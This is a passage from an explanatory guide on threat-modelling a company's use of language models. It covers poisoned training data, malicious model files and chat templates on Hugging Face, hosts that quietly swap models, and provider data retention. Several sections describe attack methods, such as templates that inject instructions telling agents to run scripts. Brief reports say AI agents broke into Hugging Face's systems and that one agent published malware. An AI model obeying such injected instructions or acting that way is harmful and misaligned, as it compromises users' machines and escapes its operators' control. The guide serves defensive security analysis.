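Methods that read a model's internal activity don't work on a hosted service that returns only text. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files and can't examine a model that customers reach only through the provider's interface. A customer could send many test prompts to look for the trigger, but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all. If the host runs an open-weight model, the customer can scan the published copy, but the result doesn't show whether the copy on the host's servers is safe.

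Downloading the model lets the insurer scan the file before and after fine-tuning. If a scan finds a trigger, the insurer has a strong reason to reject the model, but it should take only a little reassurance from a clean result.

### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

Researchers who controlled the training data created all the successful backdoors above. Outside experiments, junk from the web has reached public archives and probably some commercial models, but there is no well-documented public case of an outsider harming a company by deliberately poisoning the pre-training data of a model it used.

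One explanation is that the attack is a poor choice for most criminals. They have to publish the text, wait for a provider to collect it and train on it, and hope that the victim picks that provider's model. They can't test the result until the model comes out, and a change in the filters can waste the effort. Submitting a convincing fake invoice would be a better way to get money from the insurer this year.

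In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) object more broadly that academic attacks on AI often ignore real operating conditions and may fail outside the laboratory. An attacker who can already get into a company's systems will often find it more practical to attack the AI there by conventional means.

The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it seems because victims are unlikely to notice an attack when one wrongly approved claim looks much like any other mistake. Attackers with a political aim or government backing may also accept delays and failures that would deter a thief.

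The evidence supports a modest response from the insurer. It should keep the public web on its attack surface diagram and scan the model it downloads, since both are cheap. It would be hard to justify spending more on defending against poisoned web pages than on protecting the claims archive or the model file. Fraudsters already write some of the training examples in the archive, and a criminal can replace the model file without waiting for anyone to train a model.

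## What can be attacked between the provider and the customer?

The insurer can download a model or use one that runs on somebody else's machines. A download involves more parties than the full drawing of the insurer's system shows. Customers get many open-weight models from a model hub such as Hugging Face, which had nearly 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026. A repository is one model's folder on the hub. It contains the weights, usually with a configuration file that describes the model's structure and a page of notes, and sometimes with extra program code.

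The full drawing showed two possible attackers at the hub: its own staff and someone with the provider's password. The list is incomplete because the insurer may also use files that other people made, and it needs software to load them.

| Part | What it does | Who could write to it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and name | Show whose model it is | Anyone who opens an account with a similar name, or steals the real one | The customer downloads the attacker's files |
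| Weights file | Holds the model's parameters | The account holder | Changed behaviour or, in some file formats, control of the computer |
| Configuration and custom code | Describe the model and add any program it needs | The account holder | Control of the computer |
| Chat template | Assembles the text the model reads | The account holder | Hidden instructions in the conversation |
| Converted or compressed copy | Makes the model run on other software or smaller machines | Whoever made the copy | All of the above, under a familiar model's name |
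| Adapter | Adds a small set of changes to a base model's weights | The adapter's author | The same as with a weights file, even if the base model is clean |
| Loading software | Reads the files and starts the model | Its developers | Control of the computer |

Most of the attacks that researchers found on model hubs in 2026 targeted the customer's computer rather than the model's answers. An attacker who gets into that computer can steal passwords, copy the claims archive or change the weights directly. All of this is possible within minutes of a successful attack, whereas a backdoor planted through training data takes months.

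### Impostors on the hub

In May 2026, somebody published a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the fake had almost the same description as the original. Its files included a program that users had to start themselves. The program then downloaded malware for stealing passwords and other data from Windows machines.

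The fake reached first place on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer thought somebody had probably inflated the download count. If so, the count is weak evidence of how many people ran the malware and a poor reason to trust a model.

Another group of impostor repositories appeared in September 2026, posing as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight language model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 of them under seven accounts. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads. The most downloaded one, with 28,412, contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

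Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the cryptocurrency-mining script because they looked for known malware and dangerous file types, and the script looked like ordinary program code. After the hub removed the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, so some people ran the script, but nobody knows how many. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later.

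Fake models also take less work to make than they used to. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model containing a credential-stealing program. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

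A customer can detect an impostor by following the link from the provider's own website, but that doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the provider's real account. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that in December 2023, Lasso Security found exposed access tokens for more than 600 accounts at organisations including Google, Meta and Microsoft. A token works like a password, and one with write permission would let whoever found it replace a genuine model without changing its name. The hub itself can also be attacked. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and reached credentials, although Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models.

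### Model files that run programs

A weights file should contain only numbers, but some formats, such as the older Python format pickle, can also contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. One repository from March 2026 was presented as a Qwen2 model but held a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) records 108 downloads in three days. None of the hub's scanners had flagged the file, though some had not yet finished. Its size should have been a warning, since 10.2 kilobytes can hold only about 5,000 parameters at the usual two bytes each.

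One of the hub's scanners, Picklescan, checks pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs, a security company, points out that such a list can't keep up with new threats. Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions missing from the list that could run an attacker's code. ReversingLabs also found malicious models with broken pickle files that Picklescan could not scan properly.

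Adapters have the same problem. An adapter is a small file of changes that the loading software applies to a base model, so a company can customize the model without storing a second full copy. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described two adapter files that searched the computer for sensitive information and contacted outside servers as soon as somebody loaded them. The hub had marked the repository as unsafe but still offered it for download. Checking the base model gives an insurer very little protection if it then adds an unchecked adapter.

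The newer Safetensors format stores numbers and short descriptions but no executable code. Using it removes this way of taking over the computer but doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

### When the safety setting fails

Some models need program code that the standard loading software doesn't include. Their makers put it in the repository, and a setting determines whether the software may run it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice on a large scale in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* and called it a critical security concern. The fake Qwen2 models from September relied on such code. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the setting is off by default, and many companies forbid their staff to turn it on.

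Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code without any warning, even with the setting off. Versions released from 29 August 2025 until the fix on 4 March 2026 contained the flaw.

The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in that period, but an attack also required an optional package, which had only about 1.7 million. The smaller number is a better guide to how many systems were exposed, though neither measures the number of attacks. Even the smaller number is a rough guide, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and a ready-made copy of a whole system can include the package without a separate download.

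Customers were slow to update. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. An insurer that records which model it uses should therefore also record the version of the software that loads it.

OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2290* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a second, similar flaw in Transformers. For one type of model, the untrusted configuration file could override the user's safety setting. In 2026, Zafran Security also found several similar flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) explains that the library checked a repository for custom code and loaded the code later. In one case, an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Hugging Face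 fixed the Diffusers flaws on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to when the code is loaded.

In each case, the insurer would have thought it was downloading only data when it was also downloading a program. The same mistake appears in the insurer's drawing if the arrow from the hub leads straight to a store for the downloaded model. The drawing should show the loading software as a process between the hub and the store. In the STRIDE table, elevation of privilege applies only to processes, so if that process is missing, the analyst won't ask whether a model file could gain rights on the insurer's network.

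### The Malspark scan

Before a language model replies, the software that runs it passes the conversation through a chat template, a short script that marks who wrote each message and assembles the exact text the model reads. The template can also add text that never appears in the chat window. Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF files, which contain both the weights and the template.

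Researchers had already shown in the laboratory that an attacker could hide instructions in a template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* surveyed GGUF templates on a large scale because most users can't easily see the instructions in a template. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found real attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

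The models came from two campaigns. In the larger one, an account called Mir2k published two models with a Windows program hidden in a part of the file that loading software never reads, so the models worked normally. Their templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November, days after the upload, Mir2k replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who ran that command would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

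The smaller campaign, with three models from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained a very common phrase, the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

All five models were advertised as versions with their safety restrictions removed. Users want these versions, but the original provider rarely publishes them, so users are accustomed to getting them from strangers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, counts more than 6,500 such models on the hub in July 2026. The insurer does not need one, but it might well want a compressed copy of an ordinary model, and those also often come from third parties.

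### Why downloads are not victims

Malspark's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but according to the report, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. One person may download a model several times. Downloading a model also did not cause an infection. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), 1,946 of the downloads were of the Mir2k models, which did harm only if somebody ran the command on Windows. People who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that would prompt them to start it.

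*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the download counters had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the models. This total leaves out some copies. One of the timdedid models was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

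The five malicious models found among 3.27 million are a lower bound on the number that had been on the hub. The scan checked only for malicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, and only 226,310 of the repositories contained such files. It would not have found a backdoor in the weights. It also covered only one hub on one day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories.

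Other scans produced very different numbers. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That is over 10,000 times as many models as Malspark found, but a suspicious issue is often not an attack. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on hosted models, cites a third scan, which traced what a model's code does when it loads and found 91 malicious models. These numbers can't be averaged or compared as rates of infection, because each scan defined the problem differently.

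The hub's own checks also have gaps. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the company's documentation. A model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even when compressed to four bits per parameter, so the scan would skip many of the most important files.

### What checksums and signatures prove

A checksum is the digital fingerprint that the insurer compared with the provider's in the earlier example. A program calculates it from the whole file, so changing even one character produces a different result. Two files with the same checksum are, for all practical purposes, the same. Cornelißen used checksums to identify the model on Ollama as one of Malspark's five without downloading it.

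Checksums also protect against later changes. An insurer that had approved a model could record its checksum and refuse any later file that didn't match. This would have kept out Mir2k's new templates. But the approved file already contained the hidden program, so its checksum would still have matched. Cornelißen points out that a checksum shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is harmless.

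A checksum is also only as trustworthy as the place it comes from. If the insurer reads it on the same hub page as the model, an attacker who has taken over the account can replace both. The provider can address this by signing the file's checksum with a secret key, which lets anyone verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who has only the hub password can't produce a valid signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since.

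| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since signing? | Yes |
| Did the provider sign it? | Yes, if the public key is really the provider's and nobody has stolen the secret one |
| Is the file free of malware? | No |
| Did the provider train the model on sound data? | No |

The last row matters most for the provider's data collection, because an honest provider can unknowingly train a model on poisoned web pages and then sign it. A record of how the provider made the model might help here, but a signature on only the weights file doesn't include one.

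Compressing a model produces a different file, so the provider's signature no longer matches it. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but the insurer then has to trust that person's key and work. An insurer with the skills is better off downloading the signed original and compressing it itself. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the provider's signature won't match the fine-tuned model either. The insurer should sign its own finished model so that it can detect later changes made on its own servers.

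### Does a hosted service run the model the customer paid for?

A customer of a hosted service never receives the model file, so it avoids most of the attacks above, and the provider's staff have to deal with them instead. But the customer also can't calculate the file's checksum.

Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted service into five layers. With an ordinary public service, the provider runs the first three.

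| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model supply | Training data, base model, post-training and any versions fine-tuned for customers |
| Inference runtime | The software and chips that run the model for many customers at once |
| Interface and metering | The part that identifies callers, applies limits, returns answers and counts tokens for the bill |
| Context assembly | The customer's program, which combines instructions, questions and documents into a prompt |
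| Output and use | The answers people read and the actions that tools carry out |

They also draw five trust boundaries. The first separates callers from the interface. The second separates customers who share machines, because one customer's requests can affect how quickly another's are answered, and that timing can reveal what the other customer sent. The third separates the developer's instructions, the user's input and outside content such as web pages within the prompt. Current models don't enforce this boundary because they receive all three as one sequence of tokens. The fourth separates the customer from the provider, including any reseller between them. The fifth separates the provider from its own suppliers of data, models and software.

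The first layer and the fifth boundary match von der Assen and colleagues' recommendation. Zhou and colleagues put training data on the diagram of a service whose customers never see that data. This shows that a second team also needed to include training data to have a place for known attacks. It doesn't show that customers who copy the diagram make better decisions, because Zhou and colleagues included the data to classify research.

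The insurer's own diagrams have so far ignored the fourth boundary. If the insurer switched to a hosted model, it would have to trust the host to run the right one. A host could save money by secretly using a smaller or more heavily compressed model. A reseller could do the same while claiming to pass every request on to a well-known provider. Zhou and colleagues call the property at stake service integrity and define it with two conditions, which must hold for every input x in the customer's workload 𝒳:

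D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

In the first condition, M\* is the model in the contract and S is whatever the service actually runs. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so S(x) and M\*(x) are distributions that give the probability of each possible output for the input x. D is an agreed measure of the distance between the two distributions. The small allowance ε covers harmless differences, such as those caused by two types of chip rounding numbers differently.

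The second condition concerns the bill. τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used for input x, π is the published price formula, and c(S, x) is the amount charged. If the price is €10 per million tokens and a claim uses 3,000, the charge should be three cents. A host that reports 4,000 tokens and charges four cents breaks this condition.

Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens without seeing them. Hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. A host that makes the model reason at needless length meets the second condition, because it used the tokens it charged for, but breaks the first, because the contracted model would not have produced them.

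A customer can't detect either kind of cheating from a single answer, because a poor answer may come from the wrong model or the right one. Customers need many answers to the same questions to tell the difference. A method called model equality testing compares a set of answers from the service with a set from a trusted copy of the weights. With an average of ten answers per question, it detected a typical distortion about 77% of the time.

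Gao and colleagues (not the team that sorted backdoor attacks into six groups) invented the method and used it in mid-2024 to check 31 services offering Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. That doesn't prove fraud, since a host may openly compress a model or set it up incorrectly. The audit is more than two years old, but it shows that a customer who picks a model by name may get something else.

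An insurer that uses a hosted open-weight model can run this test itself. If the weights are secret, the insurer has no trusted copy and can only compare the model's current answers with older ones. This comparison will reveal a change, but not whether the model was the right one to begin with. In either case, the test can't check whether the bill is correct.

### Protections that depend on the provider

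Some stronger protections use cryptography to let the provider run the model without reading the customer's question, or prove that it performed the promised calculation. Others use chips that hide data from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement of what software they are running.

Zhou and colleagues examined ten protections of these two kinds and found that a customer can't adopt any of them alone. The cryptographic methods require the provider to carry out its half of the procedure. With the special chips, the provider has to switch the protection on and let customers check the signed statements.

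The cryptographic methods are also still far too slow. One needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. The chips are much closer to everyday use, adding less than 7% overhead to most requests in one test. The main obstacle is whether providers are willing to be checked. Even if they are, a chip's signed statement can show which model ran but, like a signed file, can't show what the provider trained it on.

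Researchers have paid little attention to dishonest hosts. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of hosted language models: 52 on attacks, 50 on defences and 18 on measurements or benchmarks.

| Topic | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Whether the model follows its rules and instructions | 53 |
| Privacy of users and their data | 46 |
| Secrecy of the model and of customers' prompts | 25 |
| Service integrity | 7 |
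| Availability and cost | 5 |
| Tracing and accountability | 5 |

The first topic's real share is probably larger, because the reviewers included only a sample of the many studies on it. Of the 50 defences, 20 protect against the provider or a reseller, but only two of the 70 attack and measurement studies examine hosts that misreport what they run or charge. Five studies deal with attackers in the supply chain, and none of the 50 defences is aimed at those attackers. Some defences against them exist outside the review, which covers only models offered or used as services. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, works on model files. But a customer of a hosted service has little published research to rely on.

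Customers can adopt six of the 20 defences against the provider without its help. Five remove or disguise sensitive words before a prompt leaves the customer's network, and the sixth is model equality testing. The insurer has to negotiate for anything stronger. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and none requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used, so an insurer that wants such checks has to get them written into its contract.

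## What does the provider collect from its customers?

If the insurer switches to a hosted model, it has to send every claim it wants sorted outside its network. Its drawings so far have an arrow from the provider to the insurer for the model file. A hosted service also needs an arrow from the insurer to the provider, for claims and other data. Zhou and colleagues count prompts, uploaded files, conversation history and the model's answers as user data. The provider may also collect staff ratings of those answers, and a customer that fine-tunes a hosted model uploads a whole dataset.

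The provider can store recent traffic from this arrow and use software to check it for abuse, have a person read some of it, and train a future model on it. Providers have separate rules for each use. A provider that promises not to train on a claim may still store it and let an employee read it.

### Storage and human review

Providers store traffic partly because some misuse only shows up across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work.

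OpenAI logs the use of its API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model. By default, it keeps these logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Google keeps logs from its developer API for 55 days, according to its *Additional usage policies*. On its cloud platform, Google normally logs prompts to its own models only if an automatic check finds suspicious activity. It can then keep them for up to 90 days, compared with 30 days in September 2025. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

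Some features also need storage to work. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. If a customer on Google's cloud platform lets a model look things up in Google Maps, Google stores the prompts and answers for 30 days, and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes no way to turn this off. An insurer that used Maps to check accident locations would therefore create another store of claims data.

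Providers usually store more conversations than their staff can review. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it stores under its Covered Models policy. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automatic check flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. Personal accounts get less protection. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read users' content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

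### Who trains on what

The table compares the main terms as of late 2026, except for the rules on training for Google's developer API, which come from the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

| Account | Does the provider train on conversations? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
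| OpenAI, business and API | No, unless the organisation opts in | API logs for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, personal | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic, business apps | No, unless the customer allows it | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, API | No, unless the customer allows it | Up to 30 days for most models |
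| Google, personal Gemini | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off |
| Google, developer API, free | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | 55 days for abuse checks |
| Google, developer API, paid | No | 55 days for abuse checks |
| Google, cloud platform | No, unless the customer gives permission | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days |

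All of these periods have exceptions, such as legal duties to keep data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company can keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the conversation's safety scores for up to seven. That page also gives the 30-day limit for the API, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company doesn't store API conversations by default for most models. An insurer that cares about the difference should have its contract state which applies.

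Rating an answer can let a provider train on a conversation it would otherwise exclude. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In Anthropic's business products, the same click lets Anthropic store the conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how an organisation's owner can remove the buttons. Feedback on Gemini can include the last 24 hours of chats and any uploaded files. An insurance claims handler who rates one answer as poor could therefore send the provider a policyholder's medical report.

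OpenAI also rewards API customers for sharing data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes sharing settings that are off by default and that only an organisation's owner can turn on. Some customers who share their traffic get up to a million free tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. Customers who share data from one type of fine-tuning pay less to use the resulting model. An owner could turn on sharing to cut the bill without asking whoever maintains the threat model.

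### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic changed its terms for personal accounts in August 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that the company had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but would now train on all users' chats unless they opted out. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who allowed training. Business accounts and the API kept their old terms.

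The next change did affect businesses. Some had zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic deleted prompts and answers as soon as it had responded, except where it kept them to comply with the law or address misuse. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

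Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement after companies complained. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes a planned system that would let customers keep the stored data in cloud storage they control. Until it is ready, some customers can use the Fable models without having their data stored. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum of 30 days and says that Anthropic may withdraw the temporary arrangement.

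Other companies have similar rules. When customers use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models or several of OpenAI's newer models through Google's cloud platform, Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days unless the model's maker has approved an exemption. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. The stated reason in each case is safety monitoring, and none of the three companies uses these logs as general training data by default.

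### How customer data can leak

A thief who gets into the provider's systems can copy whatever is there at the time. If a customer sends λ claims a day and the provider keeps each one for T days, the store settles at

N = λT

Suppose the insurer sends 2,000 claims a day. If the provider stores each claim for 30 days, it holds 60,000 at any moment, and if it stores them for 55 days, it holds 110,000. The provider collects rated conversations more slowly but keeps them much longer. If staff rated the answers to 1% of claims and the provider kept those conversations for five years, it would eventually hold 36,500 of them. Switching off the rating buttons could protect about 60% as many claims as eliminating the 30-day log, which would be much harder to negotiate.

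Data can also leak through a model trained on it. Encrypting the training data doesn't prevent this, as Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*, point out, because the model can reveal what it learned. Training a language model raises the probability it gives to the next token of each training text. If it has memorised a text, someone who types the beginning may get the rest. For a beginning p and a continuation of n tokens, the probability of an exact copy is

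P(s₁ … sₙ | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | p, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to about 0.5%, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times would still expect around five exact copies. The attacker would then have to pick them out from the invented text.

Zhou and colleagues cite research that recovered training data from commercial production models, even after safety training meant to make them refuse such requests. This shows that the models had memorised some of their data. It doesn't show how likely an attacker is to recover a particular claim, which would depend on how strongly the model had memorised it.

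The insurer's own fine-tuned model may be a bigger worry, because the insurer trained it on claims and fine-tuned models tend to repeat training examples when someone prompts them in the right way. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on this tendency. Outsiders have little chance to try such prompts if only claims handlers use the model, but anyone can try them if the insurer also uses it for a chatbot on its website.

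### How customers can change the model

In AI Studio, its developer tool, Google sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks the user to pick the better one. Google uses these votes to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Comparisons like these are standard in post-training, so anyone who can vote may be able to write a small part of the training data.

The effect of false votes depends on how many honest ones there are. A common way to use votes is to give each answer a score r, chosen so that the difference between two scores matches the votes:

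r_A − r_B = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

Suppose 10,000 people compare two answers to a popular question and 8,000 prefer answer A. The difference between the answers' scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. An attacker who adds 50 votes for B reduces it only to 1.36. But suppose only 20 people have voted on a question about a small insurer, 16 of them for A. The same 50 votes then change the difference from 1.39 to −1.22, and training favours B. A model also learns from votes on similar questions, which could dilute the false votes or spread their effect. Still, rare subjects are the easiest targets, because there are few honest votes to outweigh the false ones.

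When they describe ratings, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain how they protect raters' privacy, but not how they screen out dishonest ratings. The two aims can conflict. For example, Anthropic removes user and customer identifiers from feedback before using it, which could make it harder to find everything one attacker submitted.

Fine-tuning services give customers more control. One of the six types of attacker that Zhou and colleagues describe is a customer who uploads fine-tuning data to remove a model's safety training or plant a behaviour. Researchers have done both on hosted models, including in the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor experiment. The direct harm is limited to people who use the fine-tuned version, because the provider's general model stays the same.

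This changes if the customer shares its fine-tuning data. The insurer's archive contains claims written by policyholders, and some are fraudulent. If the insurer turned on OpenAI's sharing setting, a false claim could pass from the claim form to the archive, then to OpenAI's training data, and then into a model that other insurers use. The claim form would then be an entry point to those insurers' systems too. A single archive would be a tiny part of OpenAI's data, so any effect would probably be small, but the people who can write to the archive include fraudsters with a motive.

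### What "not used for training" removes

Suppose the insurer sends claims to a hosted model through a business account and labels them "not used for training" on its diagram. The law firm in the case study set aside training-stage threats to its client data for the same reason. The table covers each item on the insurer's list.

| Threat | Does the label remove it? |
|---|---|
| A future general model repeats a policyholder's details | Yes, while the terms and settings stay the same and nobody submits a rating |
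| False claims influence the provider's general models | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A thief copies claims from the provider's logs | No |
| The provider's staff read a claim that an automatic check flagged | No |
| The insurer's own fine-tuned model repeats past claims | No, because fine-tuning is training |
| Fraudsters' old claims distort the fine-tuned model | No |
| Outsiders poisoned the data the provider had already used | No |
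| Hidden instructions in a claim change the model's answer | No |

The label removes two of the eight threats, and only while a condition holds. A claims handler can break the condition by rating an answer or by pasting a claim into a personal account, which has different terms. An owner can break it by accepting free tokens. The provider can also change its terms, as Anthropic did for personal accounts in 2025.

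The label can also stay true while the risk grows. If the insurer had a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic and wanted to move to Claude Fable 5, the API would at first reject its requests. An administrator could fix this by turning on 30-day storage for one workspace (a separate area within the organisation's account). Anthropic still wouldn't train on the claims, so the label wouldn't need editing, but a thief could find up to 60,000 claims where there had been almost none. The insurer would do better to record storage, human review and training separately, with the product, account type, settings and date for each, and to recheck them whenever it changes models.

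Customers who check their training settings late may not be able to undo earlier use of their data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that when users of personal accounts switch training off, Anthropic stops using their chats for future training, but the chats remain in training runs that have already started and in models already trained.

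## How can a threat model handle parts that cannot be inspected?

A provider's terms describe what it does with its customers' data, but the insurer has much less information about the web pages, labels and filters used to build the model. The insurer still has to decide which attacks through them to take seriously. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid at Intel, offers a method for deciding this.

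An analyst using a catalogue such as ATLAS usually picks an attack and follows its steps through the system. The Intel researchers point out that this requires a view of every stage, which most customers don't have. They start from the assets instead. For each asset, the analyst records what an attacker could do to it. If the asset was made elsewhere, the analyst also records an assumption about what an attacker could have done to it before it arrived, and the reasons for that assumption.

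### Eight assets and nine capabilities

The researchers sort everything worth protecting in an AI system into eight types.

| Asset type | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A new claim, with the instructions the insurer adds to it |
| Outputs | "Pay at once" or "possible fraud" |
| Output details | The model's confidence in its answer |
| Datasets | The provider's web text, the archive of past claims |
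| Model parameters | The weights in the downloaded file |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | A rule that each new version must sort 95% of test claims correctly |
| Validation or monitoring results | A report that the model often misses staged thefts |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that people choose, such as how long to train |

Test results are on the list because a report of the model's weak spots would be a useful guide for a fraudster.

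A capability is the degree to which an attacker can read, change, add to or withhold an asset. Security engineers traditionally consider confidentiality, integrity and availability. The researchers divide confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and keep availability as one, for a total of nine.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy the claims archive |
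| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Read one branch office's claims |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its effects | Work out from the model's answers which claims the insurer used to approve |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | Count the claims processed each hour |
| Make arbitrary changes | Rewrite any of it | Edit the archive with an administrator's password |
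| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it within constraints | Alter labels subtly enough to get past a supervisor |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Change the model by poisoning its training data |
| Contribute | Add to it without reading the rest | File a claim that ends up in the archive |
| Withhold | Stop others from using it | Delete the archive |

"Contribute" is the capability a conventional security review is most likely to underrate. A policyholder who files a claim adds one record to the archive but can't see or edit anyone else's. In an ordinary database, a false record mostly affects that one claim, but in training data it can affect other people's claims too. Hidden instructions in a document work similarly, because their author adds text to a prompt without seeing the rest of it.

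A stronger capability usually includes weaker ones. Someone who can change the archive arbitrarily can also read it, contribute to it and withhold it by deleting it. Someone who can only contribute controls almost nothing except their own additions.

### From a web page to the model's answers

An attacker who controls one part of an asset normally has weaker control over the whole. In one of the researchers' examples, a dataset combines a source the attacker controls with one the attacker can't reach. People inspect the data while labelling it, so the attacker can make only limited changes to the first source. The attacker can only contribute to the combined dataset.

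The same reasoning applies to a blogger whose pages the provider collects:

| Asset | The blogger's capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The blogger's own page | Make arbitrary changes | The blogger owns it |
| The provider's copy of the page | Make limited changes | The text has to get past the filters |
| The whole training dataset | Contribute | The blogger can't read or edit the other pages |
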